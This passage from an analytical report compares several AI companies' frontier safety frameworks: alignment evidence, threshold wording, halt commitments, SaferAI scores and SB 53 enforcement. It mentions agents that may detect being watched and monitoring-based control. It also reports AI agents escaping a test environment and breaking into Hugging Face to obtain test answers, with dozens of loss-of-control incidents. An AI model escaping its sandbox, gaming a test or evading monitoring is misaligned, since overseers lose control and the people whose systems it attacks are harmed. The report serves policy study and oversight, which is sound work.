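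Meta has gone slightly further by promising to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including "acquiescence to shutdown", to test models against it, and to publish the results. The specification has no pass mark either, but outsiders could at least see how often a model failed.

### Whether the evidence has to grow with capability

A more capable model can do more harm if it is untrustworthy, so one might expect a company to require better evidence of alignment at each higher tier. The table compares what five frameworks require, including Google DeepMind's for contrast.

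| Framework | For less capable models | For more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Evidence that the model is too weak to undermine control | Evidence that monitoring would catch it, with nothing settled for models that can evade monitoring |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No evidence about alignment | Adequate safeguards, with no specific test of alignment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Lying on MASK below 50% | The same |
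| Microsoft, February 2026 | No evidence about alignment | A lower autonomy rating before release, but no specific test of alignment |
| Meta, April 2026 | None below the first checkpoint | Example limits on two propensity tests, and a safety case if the model could substantially contribute to a scenario |

Of the eight companies' frameworks, only Meta's requires more evidence about a model's tendencies as its capabilities grow, but its numerical limits are introduced at one point and then stay the same. The strongest models of late 2026 are already well past the two-hour checkpoint, and a future model that could work alone for a year would face the same example limits on MASK and Agent Misalignment. The safety case could be more demanding, but Meta has not specified what it must show, and uses it partly to decide between High and Critical.

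Google DeepMind's requirements become harder to meet, but they concern control rather than alignment. A developer could satisfy them even with an untrustworthy model, as long as the monitoring worked.

The version of Anthropic's framework that applied for most of 2025 came closer to the missing rule by tying a specific requirement for evidence about misalignment to a capability threshold. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Microsoft and Amazon could have attached a similar requirement to their own thresholds for automated research.

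A fixed limit becomes less protective as models work for longer. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong, on average, once in every 1,000 hours of work. The chance of at least one such act during a task is

- 0.2 percent for a task of two hours
- 3.9 percent for a task of 40 hours, or one working week
- 86 percent for a task of 2,000 hours, or about one working year

To keep the risk on the year-long task at 0.2 percent, the company would need an agent that went wrong about 1,000 times less often. To show this, testers would need roughly 1,000 times as many hours in which nothing went wrong, and would have to be confident that the agent had not detected that it was being watched. No company could collect that much evidence just by running the agent longer before each release. For long tasks, companies would have to either rely on monitors that catch mistakes early or stop the agent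 at intervals so that people can check its work.

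## How precisely the top tiers are defined

A top tier restrains a company only if people can tell when a model has reached it and what the company must do next. The table compares the eight frameworks on three points: whether an outsider could tell that a model had reached the top tier, whether the company fixed its response in advance, and who decides. It covers the versions current at the Paris summit, except for Nvidia's, which is the August 2025 edition.

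| Company | Operative words | Could an outsider tell? | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | No | "Stop development" if the risk "cannot be mitigated" | Senior managers |
| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" (weapons) | Only if Microsoft publishes the rating | Lower the rating or "pause" | Senior executives or their delegates |
| G42 | "could facilitate" threats, with "maximum" safeguards at level 4 | No | Restrict deployment or pause development if safeguards fall short | An internal governance board has oversight |
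| xAI | "X%" | Yes, once the numbers were final | Improve safeguards, unless benefits outweigh the risk | Not specified |
| Amazon | "reliably" (weapons), "fully automating" (AI research) | Only in an extreme case | "Will not deploy" without appropriate safeguards | Senior leaders |
| Cohere | No tier, only a ban on significant regressions | No | Investigate and mitigate before launch | Chief scientist |
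| NAVER | "Special" purpose and a high need for guardrails | No | "Should not be deployed" | The board or its risk committee |
| Nvidia | "Undefined" capabilities, or acting without user approval | Often | Detailed assessment and approval | An independent committee, possibly Nvidia's own |

Nvidia's top score is the easiest for outsiders to check, because customers can see whether an agent acts without asking them. But the score describes a kind of product, and many harmless agents would get it. Outsiders could tell whether a model had reached Amazon's thresholds only in an extreme case, such as amateurs finding valuable new software flaws with one of its public models. A model could reach the threshold for automated research without anyone outside Amazon knowing the model existed.

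### One result under eight frameworks

Suppose a company finds that its new general-purpose chatbot raises the share of untrained people who could make and use a known biological weapon from 2% to 12%. The eight frameworks would treat this result very differently.

- Microsoft would probably rate the model Critical, because it significantly helps people with little skill.
- The model would meet G42's threshold for biological threats.
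- Amazon could put the model below its threshold, because a success rate of 12 percent is hardly reliable.
- Meta, on a strict reading, would not rate the model Critical, because a few people would succeed without it.
- xAI would check whether safeguards kept Grok's benchmark scores under its limits. The study itself would not count.
- NAVER would withhold the chatbot until it had additional safeguards.
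- Cohere could launch the chatbot if the previous version was equally dangerous.
- Nvidia would probably have scored the model MR5 before anyone ran the study.

All eight companies would presumably want to keep such a model away from the public. But Amazon could leave it out of its top tier because its definition says "reliably", and Meta could do the same because its definition says "uniquely".

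A passage METR quotes from G42's full framework defines the threshold more specifically than the phrase "could facilitate" does. It describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or that helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. This is about as precise as Microsoft's wording, but G42 does not specify which capabilities call for level 4 safeguards instead of level 3.

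### Vague triggers and vague responses

A framework can be vague about what puts a model in the top tier, which lets a company keep a dangerous model out of it. It can also be vague about what the company must do once a model is in the tier, in which case the company can carry on much as before.

G42 defines its response more firmly than the trigger for it. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level a model needs, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security level. G42 also specifies what "maximum" means at level 4, where deployment safeguards must withstand concerted attempts at misuse, even with support from state programmes. However, Stelling and colleagues found that G42 defines the measures in detail only for levels 1 to 3.

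Meta's 2025 framework has the opposite weakness. It describes the outcomes Meta wants to prevent fairly well, but doesn't make clear when a dangerous model would be safe enough to release. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75 percent for describing those outcomes, the highest score of any company, but 10 percent for defining how good its safeguards against misuse must be, because Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without explaining what counts as moderate.

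Vague triggers are easier to excuse than vague responses. Nobody yet knows exactly which test results show that a model could help a novice build a weapon, so a company may have to rely on judgement. But it does not need better tests to decide how it will respond once it has made that judgement.

A company that does not yet understand a danger has good reason to leave its safeguards unspecified, but it can still commit to what it will do until it has them. In the second version of its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Microsoft also had not settled its security measures for Critical models, but it did not make further development wait for them.

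### Promises to halt

In its December 2025 edition, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. These commitments vary widely in strength. Microsoft "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia's framework counts because of a single phrase about pausing "when necessary".

Stelling and colleagues graded how clear and binding each company's policy on halting development was. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received the highest score, 50 percent, and the other eight companies received 25 percent or less. These scores conflict with METR's findings on three of the companies covered here. METR found conditions for halting development at Microsoft and G42 but not at xAI, while Stelling and colleagues scored xAI above both.

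METR's reading seems closer to the text. xAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which is a weaker promise than Microsoft's "will" or G42's "must". A shutdown also applies to a system that is already running, whereas a halt to development would stop xAI from building the next one. Microsoft still has to judge whether it has "sufficiently" mitigated a risk, but its framework does not allow it to continue if it decides it has not.

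It therefore matters a great deal who makes that judgement, and in most of the frameworks a company executive does. NAVER gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee, and for this reason Stelling and colleagues gave it 90 percent for board oversight. They gave Microsoft 75 percent for naming the people responsible for risk, and xAI only 10 percent for explaining how it decides whether to proceed with a model.

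Outsiders have little formal power. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. Seven, including Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, NAVER and Cohere, scored zero on internal audit. G42 scored highest on external audit, at 90 percent, because it promises a yearly check of whether it has followed its framework. An auditor could confirm that G42 had tested a model on time, but might still disagree with G42 about whether the results met the threshold.

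### SaferAI's scores

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. It compares them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance.

Each of the twelve companies received a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, making 780 scores in all. A score of 10 percent means the framework barely acknowledges the criterion, 25 percent means it partially addresses it, and 50 percent means it addresses it moderately well. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The table gives the percentage scores of the eight companies covered here.

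| Company | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 18 | 17 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 27 | 23 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 16 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 21 | 22 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 11 | 14 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| NAVER | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
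| Median of all twelve | 17 | 16 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

Of the other four, Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Google DeepMind 20 and Magic 11. The median of 18 percent is between "barely acknowledged" and "partially addressed".

G42's lead over Meta comes entirely from governance. On the other three groups alone, G42 would average about 20 percent and Meta about 23. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. A company that gets advice from an organisation's experts is likely to do well on that organisation's criteria, even without any favouritism.

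The scores for risk analysis and evaluation are the most relevant to how precisely the tiers are defined, because they cover thresholds, safeguard standards, and risk tolerance. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 percent and xAI with 13 percent. No company stated both how severe a harm it would accept and how probable that harm could be. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give the probability it would tolerate.

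Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework has one of the few such thresholds, a model that speeds up AI development so much that, for several months, a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is much easier to check than "fully automating" research, at least for people who can see the company's internal progress.

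Stelling and colleagues also found that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a refusal rate above 99 percent. This seems unfair to xAI, because the August 2025 framework they scored made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That standard was lenient, but it was measurable and amounts to a refusal rate above 95 percent.

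Measures against loss of control scored lower than any other kind of safeguard, with a median of 6 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, 30 percent.

### Discretion in the wording

Stelling and colleagues identified three ways companies avoid firm commitments. They use "may" or "as appropriate" when describing important decisions, such as pausing development. They measure risk against competitors' models or safeguards. And they promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

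xAI used more of this language as it revised its framework. In February 2025, it promised that outside red-teamers would test its safeguards, and that it would notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats. By August, it no longer promised outside tests of safeguards, and it only "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind made a similar change in the third version of its framework. It had written that it "will" update the safety case for a deployed model, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

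Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified these changes to their promises. Anthropic was more open about a bigger retreat. In February 2026, it published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues point out three limits of their study. They graded published promises, so a company would score too low if its staff were careful but its document was thin, and too high if it ignored an impressive document. They checked whether a promise existed but not whether it was good, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was far too high to prevent harm. Their scores also involve judgement, and other reviewers rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, partly because it also considered what companies do beyond their frameworks.

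The low scores also partly reflect criteria taken from industries with decades of experience and accident records, so it is more useful to compare each framework with what other AI companies have already promised. A framework that combined the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Governance has the most room for improvement. The combined framework would score 75 percent there, against a median of 20, and companies could copy many of the needed practices from banks and airlines. On analysing and evaluating risks, it would score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do this well.

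The scores are also partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, and their quotations from Meta, Microsoft and NAVER match the versions those companies replaced in 2026. Meta would probably score higher now, because it has since published example limits for refusals and cyber tests. xAI would probably score lower on numerical thresholds, because it no longer publishes any.

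### The case for words over numbers

Microsoft and Meta both avoided cut-off scores for their tiers in 2025 because they considered the science of testing models too young.

This argument has considerable merit. In the hypothetical study of 50 students with a model and 50 without it, the model raised the number of successes from 20 to 30. That is an uplift of 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 39 points. Even with 400 people in each group, which is about the size of the study Nemesys ran for Amazon if that study had two equal groups, the range would be 13 to 27 points. A company with a limit of 15 points still could not be sure whether its model had exceeded it.

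The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why most companies chose capability thresholds. The forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so it has an interest in defending their choices, but it is candid about the drawbacks of each type of threshold.

| Type of threshold | What it measures | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where the eight companies use it |
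|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Easy to measure | Misses dangerous small models and catches harmless large ones | Microsoft, to choose which models to test |
| Capability | What a model can do without safeguards | Closer to the danger than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the system | Microsoft, G42, Amazon |
| Outcome | Whether a model could make a particular catastrophe possible | Allows for skills with both good and bad uses | Depends on foreseeing the right scenarios | Meta |
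| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Directly measures what matters to society | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably | None with a published limit |

xAI's cut-offs don't fit any of these types, because they measured how far safeguards lowered a model's score.

The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most promising type in the long run and notes that aviation already uses them. Regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data from many flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI companies have no comparable record. Suppose a company promised to keep the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. To confirm this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. So it would have to rely on estimates, and two competent experts could easily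 disagree by a factor of 100.

Even when a test result is unclear, a company can decide how to classify the model. Amazon applies its safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Meta, under its 2026 framework, treated Muse Spark 1.1 as High because it could not rule out that level. If a study found an uplift of 13 to 27 points and the limit was 15, Amazon's approach would place the model below the threshold, while Meta's would place it above. A company can make any tier more precise, without improving its tests, by writing a rule for such cases.

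### xAI's numbers as a test

xAI is the best test of the argument against fixed numbers, because it tried them. The results support Microsoft and Meta in one respect. xAI chose its example cut-offs poorly, and Grok 4's scores varied so much with the testing method that the same model could have passed or failed.

However, the numbers also allowed outsiders to check xAI's claims. Stelling and colleagues, for example, could point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber limits. When xAI dropped its limits, anyone who compared the two versions could see the change. If a company instead used a term like "meaningful uplift", it could gradually raise the amount of uplift it considered meaningful without changing the text, and comparing versions would not reveal this.

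xAI's experience is therefore a better argument against badly chosen numbers than against numbers in general. Meta's 2026 cyber threshold is a more promising approach. The 75 percent cut-off determines only when Meta has to look more closely, and people still make the final decision. A mistake in the number costs Meta some extra testing if it is too low, though it could let a dangerous model through if it is too high.

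This approach would also suit Microsoft's and Amazon's tiers, which are defined in words. Amazon could, for example, promise to treat any model that beats expert virologists on the VCT as having reached the weapons threshold, unless Amazon publishes evidence that novices still cannot use the model to make a weapon. Nova 2.0 Lite would have triggered that rule. Amazon might well have met the exception with the Nemesys study, but it would have had to publish much more of the evidence.

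### When a framework has legal force

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but laws in Europe and California now refer to frameworks of this kind, so the exact wording matters more.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires measurable risk tiers and ties them to the decision whether to proceed with a model. Under Measure 4.2, as METR quotes it, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. These requirements are broader than those in Amazon's framework, which restricts only deployment. But each company still decides which risks are acceptable, so the code only partly solves the problem of vague triggers.

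California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, according to the passages METR quotes. They must also describe their thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The law does not set the thresholds, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

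A law like this gives companies a reason to be vague, because precise promises are easier to enforce. Suppose one company promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and another promises to keep risk "acceptable". If both models answer 1 in 10, California could fine the first company after a simple test, but to fine the second it would have to prove that the company's own judgement of acceptable risk was wrong.

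xAI removed its 1-in-20 limit in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. There is no public evidence that the law was the reason. Meta added numbers to its framework in April, also with the law in force, but called its limits for honesty and misalignment illustrative, which would make a fine for missing them hard to justify.

The EU's requirement for measurable tiers, by contrast, encourages precision, but companies supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish the same document. A company could therefore give the AI Office precise tiers and publish vaguer ones in California. Anthropic already has two documents, its older voluntary policy and a compliance framework from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

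California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring more detail. How detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices the state makes as it begins to implement the law, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi, 2026). Those choices will matter elsewhere too, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

### Enforcement in 2026

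California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The case could have set a precedent and exposed OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

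A much more serious incident followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Safety frameworks are meant to address this kind of danger, but Pho reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the incident (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

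On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under older laws. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

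The penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 for each violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match the maximum fine for one under SB 53. But the law also allows a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Because it covers misleading statements of any kind, a company that assured the public it had strict controls could be liable even if its framework contained no measurable promise.

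Two of the eight companies covered here face a similar claim. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, four advocacy groups sued Meta and SpaceX's AI business, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The groups are seeking an injunction, arguing that the companies cannot reliably control their models.

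The same break-in during a test at Amazon would probably not have breached Amazon's framework, because a model under test has not been deployed. Microsoft's promise to pause also covers development, so before continuing the test, Microsoft would at least have had to decide whether it could sufficiently mitigate the risk.
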